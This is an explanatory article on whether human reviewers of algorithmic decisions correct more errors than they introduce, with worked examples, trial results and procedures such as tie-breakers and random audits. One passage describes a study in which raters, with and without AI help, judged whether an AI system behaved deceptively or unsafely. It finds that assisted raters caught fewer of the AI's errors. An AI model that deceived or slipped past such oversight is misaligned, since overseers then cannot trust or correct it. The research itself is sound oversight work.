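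The managers whose large adjustments helped probably knew about events the program could not account for. The students had little more than a short profile, so an estimate that was far off may have looked as plausible to them as an accurate one. The blog post gives averages but no counts, so the size of the loss is unclear.

The experiment also gives a reason to allow review. When students could not adjust the estimate they chose, 66% picked the algorithm over the equally accurate human source, and letting them adjust it raised that share by 7 percentage points. If staff would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm, an organisation might reasonably let them change its answers and accept a small loss of accuracy.

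### Teachers and a harsh AI

An experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece suggests that the direction of an error affects whether people correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, and Jang Yoon-woo described it in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business*. The teachers saw a pupil's answers, already marked, and could change the mark. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

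When teachers reviewed answers that deserved 8 out of 10 but had been given a 5, their final marks were 22% further from the true score if they thought the 5 came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the answers deserved a 2 but had been given a 5, teachers lowered the mark by about the same amount whichever label they saw. Over-reliance on the AI appeared only when it was too harsh. Teachers rated the harsh AI as more competent and responsible, apparently because they took strictness as a sign of expertise, and became suspicious of the generous one.

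Jang reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology were the most likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Humanities teachers also relied on it more than maths and science teachers did, perhaps because they have less clear marking criteria to use in challenging it. Subgroup findings are usually less certain than an experiment's main result. In the survey afterwards, most teachers doubted that an AI could mark fairly, so reviewers' stated opinions of an algorithm are a poor predictor of how they will use its answers.

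Both marks were wrong, so the comparison does not show how often teachers would have changed a correct mark to a wrong one. If the benefits office's staff also mistook strictness for competence, they might be more likely to let a wrongful refusal through than a wrongful payment. This is another reason to report a catch rate for each type of error.

### Assistance that reduced both kinds of error

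The experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, in which raters with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors, allows a fuller count. The 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, many about whether an AI system had behaved deceptively or unsafely, and the researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The unassisted raters never saw the AI's answer, so the counts for them describe what would happen if their answer replaced the AI's.

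The researchers tested two kinds of help. In one, raters chose among three possible answers from an AI model called Sonnet, each with a short justification. In the other, a model called Gemini divided the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater. The counts below are per 1,000 questions, and those for assisted raters are calculated from the published rates.

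| Who gave the final answer | AI alone | Caught | Introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | Sonnet | 127 | 155 | −28 |
| Raters choosing among three AI answers | Sonnet | 71 | 107 | −36 |
| Raters without help | Gemini | 132 | 142 | −10 |
| Raters completing divided questions | Gemini | 80 | 69 | +11 |

With either kind of help, raters caught roughly 40% fewer of the AI's errors and also introduced fewer. With the help that used divided questions, they introduced 73 fewer errors but caught 52 fewer, which is an improvement only if a missed error is less than about 1.4 times as bad as an introduced one. When the task is to stop dangerous behaviour, many people would consider a missed error worse than that. When raters judged whether plans were safe, their accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and 84.9% with the other,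 while both kinds raised accuracy on safe plans.

The +11 is the only positive net effect in the table, and it may be due to chance. The margin-of-error formula gives about ±12 per 1,000, but it doesn't account for the same raters answering many questions.

The published details suggest why raters caught fewer errors. In one design, raters picked from three answers without knowing which one the AI preferred. When the AI's preferred answer was wrong but another was right, they still seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about lying AI models, they chose it 11% of the time. In the other design, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions on one test of cultural knowledge, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

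Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the result. Each kind of help also used a different model, so readers cannot tell whether dividing the questions worked better than offering three answers or Gemini worked better than Sonnet.

### The meta-analysis of 2024 and what came after

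Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the broadest summary of such experiments in 2024. It covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, according to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. They lost accuracy when making decisions and gained when creating something, such as a text.

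The meta-analysis compares the combination with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, so its baseline is not always the algorithm. If doctors alone get 90% right, an algorithm alone gets 70%, and doctors using the algorithm get 85%, the combination counts as a loss, even though the doctors' review improved on the algorithm by 15 percentage points. An organisation that has already adopted an algorithm should look mainly at the experiments where the AI did better than people. In those, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

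When Vaccaro and her co-authors looked only at the newer experiments, from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall loss or gain. The combinations may have improved, or the smaller set of studies may have been too varied to show a loss.

Later work has not shown that people and AI generally do better together. Recchia and colleagues chose difficult questions on which a version of GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so anyone who accepted every answer would score about 75%. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Neither this experiment nor a second one, in which people researched the model's answers online, found an overall advantage for the methods tested. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong. Online research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

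Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. The participants probably did well partly because they knew the answers to some questions that the model got wrong. Someone who answers the questions they know and defers to the model on the rest can outperform it without being able to spot any flaw in its reasoning. This is a real gain, but Recchia and colleagues point out that it shrinks as models answer more questions correctly.

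In both studies of doctors, AI improved their performance but they still did worse than the AI, which matches the 2024 findings. Shi and colleagues tested many automatic rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer in 260 set-ups. The best rule in each set-up was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source, although perfect choices would have gained more than ten points. The gains in later work come from narrower arrangements, such as the fact-checking study in which people rated only the examples the AI was least sure about. These studies are not a new meta-analysis, and the average across all recent experiments could differ.

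### What laboratory rates cannot show about a system in use

In an experiment, researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, and that choice can decide the result. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to help. Raters with the divided questions caught 21.8% of Gemini's errors and overturned about 10.9% of its correct answers. At those rates, raters correct as many errors as they introduce when the AI is wrong a third of the time, and Gemini was wrong on 37% of the questions. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the same rates would mean catching about 22 errors in every 1,000 answers and introducing about 98, though the low-prevalence effect would probably change the rates.

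The studies also used a different mix of cases from the one a clinic sees. More than half of the Barrett's videos showed abnormal tissue or cancer, and the ear study left out completely normal ears. Clinics see a far higher proportion of healthy patients, so both the doctors and the AI would make different kinds of mistakes there.

Experiments can make reviewers look worse than they are by taking away information they would normally have. Endoscopists at work can move the camera closer, wash the surface and take a sample, but those in the trial could only watch a recording. The clinicians in the ear study judged each case from one still picture, without knowing the patient's symptoms. They also spent a median of three seconds on each picture, although they were allowed a minute. One of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could understand a pupil's absences, learning difficulties or troubled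 home. Teachers know such things about their own pupils, but the participants could not know them about the strangers whose answers they saw. The child-protection hotline staff did have the kind of extra information that most experiments remove.

Other differences put reviewers at a disadvantage in real use. People in a trial have no queue of waiting patients and no manager who discourages overrides, and they know somebody is checking their answers. A single session also cannot show whether, over years, staff come to trust the system or lose skills they no longer practise. Roser and colleagues note a lack of evidence on the long-term effects of AI on endoscopists' training and performance.

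Figures from systems in use are scarce and usually cover either the errors that review corrects or the errors it introduces, but not both. Chen, Jiang and colleagues cite a study of an AI system that advised clinicians in African primary care, where 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes. Clinicians therefore kept out at most 48, or 42%, close to the endoscopists' catch rate of 36%. The figure covers only harmful advice, so it doesn't show how often they rejected good advice. The figures from the skin-cancer service have a similar gap.

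An experiment also ends with the reviewer's answer, while in practice other people often act on it afterwards. A trial counts one error whether an endoscopist wrongly suspects a tumour or wrongly dismisses one. In practice, a pathologist will usually examine a sample of the suspected tumour and find none, so the patient has had an unnecessary biopsy. After a wrong dismissal, it may be years before anyone looks again.

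## Deciding which cases people should review, and how

An organisation that has counted its errors has options besides reviewing every case or none. It can give reviewers only the cases where they do more good than harm, let them change decisions in only one direction, or change who reviews cases and how.

### Choosing the cases

By the break-even formula, the benefits office's reviewers reduce errors only where the algorithm is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Suppose the algorithm's confidence scores flag 1,000 claims as doubtful, and it gets 25% of those wrong and 2.8% of the other 9,000 wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of errors and overturn 3% of correct answers in both groups.

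| Claims | Wrong answers | Caught | Introduced | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 doubtful | 250 | 100 | 23 | +77 |
| 9,000 others | 250 | 100 | 262 | −162 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 285 | −85 |

If people reviewed only the doubtful claims, the office would make 77 fewer errors than the algorithm alone, rather than 85 more, with a tenth of the work.

The plan works only if the estimated chances of error are about right, which Muric and Minton advise checking before choosing a threshold. Adjudicators could sample claims where the algorithm's estimated chance of error is 25% and check whether it got about a quarter of them wrong. Reviewers may also do worse on doubtful claims, since a file that misleads the algorithm may mislead a person too. If they still caught 40% of the errors in claims with a 25% chance of error, review would introduce more errors than it corrected if they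 overturned more than about 13% of the correct answers.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give an equivalent test in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, under which reviewing a set of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewers are more accurate on that set than the algorithm. Their algorithm uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River at The Dalles will be warmer than 18°C. Water warmer than that can harm salmon. The algorithm was right on about 93% of the days their rule sent to review, so simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered accuracy, and those who were right 95% of the time raised it.

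### Adding harm and the cost of review

A review takes staff time, and some errors are too small to be worth the trouble. The loss rule given earlier from *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* covers both. With q for the chance that an answer is right, r for the share still wrong after review, c for the cost of a review and L for the cost of an error, review is worthwhile when:

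q < 1 − r − (c ÷ L)

Suppose a review at the benefits office takes £6 of staff time and a wrong decision costs £600, so c ÷ L is 1%. After review, 17.3% of decisions on doubtful claims are still wrong, so the threshold is 81.7%. The algorithm is only 75% accurate on these claims, so the office should review them. For the other claims, 4.6% of decisions are wrong after review, so the threshold is 94.4%. The algorithm is 97.2% accurate on these, so its answers should stand.

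If an error on a doubtful claim costs less than about £78, a £6 review costs more than it saves. Under the same rule, if r and c ÷ L add up to 1 or more, review isn't worth its cost however often the algorithm is wrong.

An office has to measure r, the error rate after review, separately for each group of claims. Reviewers accept most of the algorithm's answers, so r rises with the algorithm's error rate. The error rate after review was 17.3% in one group and 4.6% in the other, although the reviewers behaved identically. An office can easily misapply the rule by treating r as a fixed property of its staff.

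The rule treats all errors as equally bad. Yu and colleagues instead weight each kind of error separately. In their main example, which uses illustrative weights, missing a warm day counts as much as doing 100 reviews, and a false alarm counts as much as doing three. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction of safe water is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of warm water only when that chance is above 33%.

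If reviewers are right only 90% of the time, the formula raises the threshold for safe predictions slightly, to about 1.4%. But no prediction of warm water is then worth reviewing, because the reviewer would wrongly clear one in ten of the days that really were warm, at a cost of 100 each. Reviewers would have to be right more than 99% of the time for even the most doubtful of these predictions to be worth reviewing.

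Yu and colleagues also tested several ways of picking days for review, using the thresholds for a perfect reviewer. A model that combined six kinds of warning sign was slightly better at ranking days by risk of error than the algorithm's confidence score. But the model led to a higher loss, equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day rather than 0.416, and sent 44% of days to review rather than 31%. With a threshold as low as 1%, small errors in the estimated risk can send many safe days to reviewers.

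An older rule of thumb sent reviewers 93% of the algorithm's errors, the most of any method, but it required them to review three-quarters of all days and had a cost of 1.244. Having the algorithm predict warm water more readily, with no reviewers, had a cost of 0.596. An office should therefore also estimate the cost of changing the algorithm's cut-off. These figures come from one river and simulated reviewers, so the ranking of methods may differ elsewhere.

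If there are too few staff to review every case that passes the test, they should start with the cases where review is expected to save the most. Each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before it, so managers can roughly estimate what another reviewer would be worth.

### Choosing a direction

In the split example, the office's 500 errors were 200 wrongful denials and 300 wrongful payments. Reviewers were good at spotting wrongful denials but let many unqualified people through. If they reviewed only the algorithm's 2,000 refusals, they would catch 120 wrongful denials and introduce 200 wrongful payments. If they reviewed only its 8,000 payments, they would catch 80 wrongful payments and introduce 85 wrongful denials. The table gives the weighted net effect of each plan, counting one wrongful payment as 1.

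| How many times worse a wrongful denial is | Review refusals only | Review payments only | Review both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80 | −5 | −85 |
| 2 | +40 | −90 | −50 |
| 5 | +400 | −345 | +55 |
| 10 | +1,000 | −770 | +230 |

Reviewing refusals is worthwhile if a wrongful denial is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. Reviewing payments is worthwhile only if a wrongful denial is at least slightly less bad than a wrongful payment, which few people would believe. Reviewing both is never the best plan, because its net benefit is the sum of the benefits of reviewing each group, and these are never both positive. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, reviewing payments as well as refusals cuts the gain from 400 to 55, and the office has to pay staff to review five times as many claims.

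The result for reviewing refusals is also more certain. At a weight of 5 it is +400 ± 111, compared with +55 ± 144 for reviewing both. Reviewing refusals is better than paying everyone without any checks unless a wrongful denial is more than 20 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

Managers may find the choice easier to judge in money. If each wrongful payment is £600, reviewing refusals costs £120,000 in wrongful payments and £12,000 in staff time. In return, 120 families receive money they were wrongly refused, at a cost of £1,100 per family.

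The bail study by Angelova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. By the rough count given earlier, judges' overrides to release defendants removed more errors than they added, while their overrides to detain added more than they removed. If the court had allowed only overrides to release, review would have improved on the algorithm, unless one considers a case of misconduct more than about 2.5 times as bad as a needless detention.

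An office can choose cases by both the direction of the decision and its chance of error. At a weight of 5, and with the reviewers' rates in the split example, it should review a refusal if the chance of error is above about 3.6% and a payment if it is above about 17%. A few very doubtful payments would still reach a reviewer.

Reviewers may behave differently once the office changes which cases they see. Staff who review only refusals would see wrong answers in 10% of cases instead of 5%, and may become more willing to override. An office that chose between reviewing refusals and approvals based on last year's counts should also expect some of the apparent gain to be luck, and should confirm it on new claims.

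### Choosing the reviewers

Averages hide large differences between reviewers. One bail judge in ten, for example, did better than the algorithm. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which David Dobolyi and others gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of how well they tell faces apart. Six face recognition systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure how good a person is at the task, as well as how good an AI model is.

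His advice is sensible, but the study measured people's agreement with the systems, not whether they overrode them correctly. Someone who sees faces much as the software does may introduce few errors but may also be fooled by the same pairs. To choose reviewers, an organisation should test candidates on cases the software got wrong and cases it got right, and compare their catch rates and false-override rates.

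Ordinary records provide only weak evidence of how well one person reviews claims. If the benefits office's 20 reviewers each handled 500 claims, an average reviewer would catch 10 errors and introduce about 14, and chance alone could move the difference between those counts by nearly 10 either way. To judge individual reviewers, the office would need planted test cases or several years of adjudicated overrides. It should then check the reviewers it chooses on fresh cases, because some will have scored well by luck. The other reviewers could still flag claims for the chosen ones to review.

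### Asking for reasons or a second signature

Requiring reviewers to write down their reasons or get a colleague's approval makes overriding more work, so they will probably do it less. That helps when reviewers override too readily, as they did at the benefits office. But the federal probation officers described earlier had to do both for their discretionary overrides, and those overrides still made predictions worse. There was no comparison group of officers who were free of these rules, so nobody can say how much worse the overrides would have been without them.

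A second signature on overrides improves decisions only if the signer can tell good overrides from bad ones. The office's reviewers make 200 good overrides and 285 bad ones, so the signer has to approve good ones more than about 1.4 times as often as bad ones for the approved overrides to correct more errors than they introduce. A signer who approved 90% of the good and half of the bad would turn the net loss of 85 correct decisions into a gain of about 37. One who approved 80% of the good and 60% of the bad would still leave a loss of 11. The signer would look at only 485 claims, so trying this would take little work. Signers will do better if they decide the claim before they read the first reviewer's reasons, since a persuasive note can lead them to approve a bad override.

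### Independent judgement with a tie-breaker

The hybrid confirmation tree is the tie-breaker method from *Beyond AI advice*, described earlier. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement. The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 existing judgements by 1,229 people on cases such as skin lesions, news headlines and offender profiles. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

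The gain came from the roughly one-third of cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice dropped their own answer 34% of the time, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time.

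*Beyond AI advice* compares the two procedures, but its averages also allow a rough comparison with the AI alone. The AI correctly disagreed with the first person in about 21 of every 100 cases and wrongly disagreed in about 13.

| Per 100 cases | Caught errors | Introduced errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the AI's advice | 10.4 | 13.9 | −3.5 |
| Tie-breaker | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |

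On average, the tie-breaker seems to have avoided the damage done by ordinary review without improving on the AI, which was right 77% of the time.

How much the tree helps depends largely on whether people make different mistakes from the algorithm. Before the benefits office bought the algorithm, its staff got 8% of claims wrong. If their error rate is still 8%, and their errors are unrelated to the algorithm's and to one another's, the researchers' formula predicts that the tree would cut the office's errors from 500 to about 138. This is probably too hopeful, because the 47% figure means that people often made the same mistake as the AI. The office could test whether the errors are related by having two members of staff decide a sample of claims without seeing the algorithm's answers.

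Accuracy also depends on the tie-breaker's skill. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, a strong tie-breaker raised accuracy by 5.6 to 17 percentage points, depending on how good the first person was, while a weak one lowered it by 1 to 3.3. Organisations could therefore keep their best people for this role, since only some cases need a tie-breaker. However, one person must decide every case without help, and a second must look at 20% to 49% of them. An office could limit this work by using the tree only for doubtful claims.

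### A trial with 48 physicians

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer is a simpler way to protect their independence, and Green and others have suggested it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach. In the trial, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. All were told that the AI helping them was 96% accurate. Half saw its answer first, and the other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

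The researchers made the AI less accurate as the session went on. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, their review lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points compared with the AI alone. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians corrected 58% of the AI's errors.

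Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who judged first had not become less accurate over the session, so they must often have abandoned a correct answer. They also lost confidence in themselves faster than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt their own judgement.

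The trial had only 24 people in each group, too few to show that judging first does harm. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, and this mismatch may have affected the two groups differently.

The trial is consistent with *Beyond AI advice* because the two procedures differ in who makes the final decision. In the trial, the person who judged first also made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, and could abandon a correct judgement. In the tree, nobody who decides has seen the AI's answer. An organisation that asks reviewers to commit to an answer should therefore send disagreements to someone else.

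### Reasons for keeping review that adds errors

An office may still want people to review cases even if it finds no selection rule, direction or procedure that makes the net effect positive. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles for a person in an automated process. Besides correcting outputs, these include taking over when the system breaks down, explaining decisions, respecting the dignity of those affected, and bearing responsibility. Lawmakers may want some of these even if accuracy suffers. In the benefits office, review would add 85 errors a year, or one in every 118 claims. The office can ask whether each reason for review justifies those errors, and whether another measure would serve the same purpose with fewer.

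#### Overrides produce data

When an algorithm decides who gets parole or a loan, no one sees how the people it refuses would have behaved. Updating the algorithm with data on only the people it accepted can make it less accurate. *Error in the Loop* (Copus, Spackman and Laqueur, 2025) accepts that most human overrides are errors but argues that these errors can be useful. Overriding a refusal reveals an outcome the algorithm can learn from, whereas overriding an acceptance removes data. The paper therefore proposes limiting overrides to refusals, where the public also most wants human oversight. In simulations with data on parole, credit and law school admissions, such overrides made the new data significantly more useful for prediction.

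The best reply is that an organisation can get the same information by accepting a small random share of the people the algorithm would refuse. A random sample also avoids a problem with overrides: reviewers pick people for reasons the algorithm may not record, so those they accept may be unlike the rest of the refused. A lender could do this easily, but a parole board would find it much harder to defend releasing prisoners at random, so the argument for human overrides is stronger there.

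The argument hardly applies to the benefits office, where an adjudicator can work out, without paying anyone, whether a refused claimant qualified. Other organisations would have to measure how much retraining on overridden cases improves the algorithm, and compare this with the improvement from retraining on the same number of randomly accepted cases. To offset a net loss as large as the office's, the extra data would have to cut the algorithm's error rate by at least 0.85 percentage points.

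#### People are owed a human hearing

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be quantified. On this view, a person who loses a benefit or their freedom has a claim to be heard by another person, even if a machine would be right more often.

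Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the strong version, a person's mere presence makes a decision more humane. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the benefit comes from what the person does, such as listening to the circumstances or letting the affected person contest the result. The weaker version does not support review as most offices practise it. A reviewer who reads a file and clicks "accept" has not listened to the claimant, who may not know that the reviewer exists.

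An office could respond to this argument by offering a hearing to everyone it refuses. Suppose 60% of the 200 wrongly refused claimants and 20% of the 1,800 rightly refused claimants asked for one. Of the 480 hearings, 120 would concern a real error. At the rates in the split example, staff would correct 72 errors and introduce 40, so the hearings would do more good than harm even if both kinds of error were equally bad. But 80 wrongly refused people would not ask, perhaps because they speak little English or have given up on officials, and the office would have to find them another way.

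Anyone relying on this argument should measure how many claimants spoke to a person who could change the decision, whether they understood the reasons, and how often hearings changed right decisions to wrong ones. The strong version of the argument is harder to test, but the office could tell claimants that human review means one extra wrong decision in 118 and ask whether they want it anyway. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, but where the data came from affected their opinion far more.

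#### Someone must answer for the decision

Unlike an algorithm, a person can be questioned, disciplined or sued, so a wronged claimant may have nobody to hold responsible if nobody signs the refusal letter. But the reviewer is often the wrong person to blame. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its steering system had let control pass from one station to another without the crew realising, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. According to an investigation that Crootof and colleagues quote, nobody who developed or installed the system had faced any known consequences.

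A better arrangement is to make a senior official answer for the whole process, including the choice of algorithm, the threshold for review and the published counts of errors caught and introduced. Unlike a reviewer with a few minutes per claim, that official can change the process. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may have to share accountability with physicians.

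An office that wants to hold reviewers accountable for individual decisions should at least record how much time, information and authority they have. It should also check whether claimants got redress after past errors, and whether anyone other than the reviewer had to explain what went wrong.

#### Reviewers may catch a sudden failure

The net effect describes review of an algorithm that is working normally, but review might be worthwhile as protection against a malfunction. The best evidence for this comes from Allegheny County, where hotline staff made better decisions than the faulty scores on their screens would have produced. In a later study of the same hotline, excerpted by The Talking Machines, racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the decisions made with the tool than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

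In a cruder example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. An audit later found that 93% of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong. Of those a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and the figures do not show how many real frauds the reviewers let go. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that review helped, though review that leaves 44% of accusations wrong is a poor safeguard.

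In the trial with physicians, the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 recordings. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned the decline afterwards, and when asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed it. Even those who did not notice rejected some wrong answers, which limited the damage, but the physicians could not have been relied on to report the decline.

Random audits are a better way to detect a rise in errors. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Price proposes that experts check random samples of medical AI's work over time instead of having clinicians supervise each use. Suppose the benefits office adjudicated 50 random claims a week and raised an alarm if seven or more were wrong. With the usual error rate of 5%, a false alarm would occur about once in 85 weeks. If the rate jumped to 20%, there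 would be a 90% chance of an alarm in the first week. If it rose to 10%, the office would more likely than not notice within three weeks. The audit would cover 2,600 claims a year, about a quarter of the caseload, and an office ten times the size would not need to audit more claims.

Software can also flag cases unlike those the algorithm learned from. When Yu and colleagues moved their algorithm to ten other river stations, their check flagged all the days for human review. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were perfect and had unlimited time. Such a check also misses any failure where the inputs still look normal.

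Whether review is worth keeping as insurance depends on how often the algorithm fails and how well reviewers cope when it does. Suppose a failure made half of the office's answers wrong for a month. At their present rates, reviewers would prevent about 154 errors in that month, so review would prevent more errors than it introduces overall only if such a month came more often than about once in two years. If an audit would stop the failure after a week, failures would have to come several times as often for review to be worth keeping.

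An organisation can measure how reviewers handle an algorithm's failure by planting a run of wrong answers that never take effect. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends planting errors and setting catch-rate thresholds at which "the machine must defer". The exercise should also record how many reviewers report a problem and how long they take, because a reviewer who corrects half the errors but reports nothing leaves the fault in place. It should include correct answers too, since reviewers who have just learned that the algorithm can fail may start overturning those as well.
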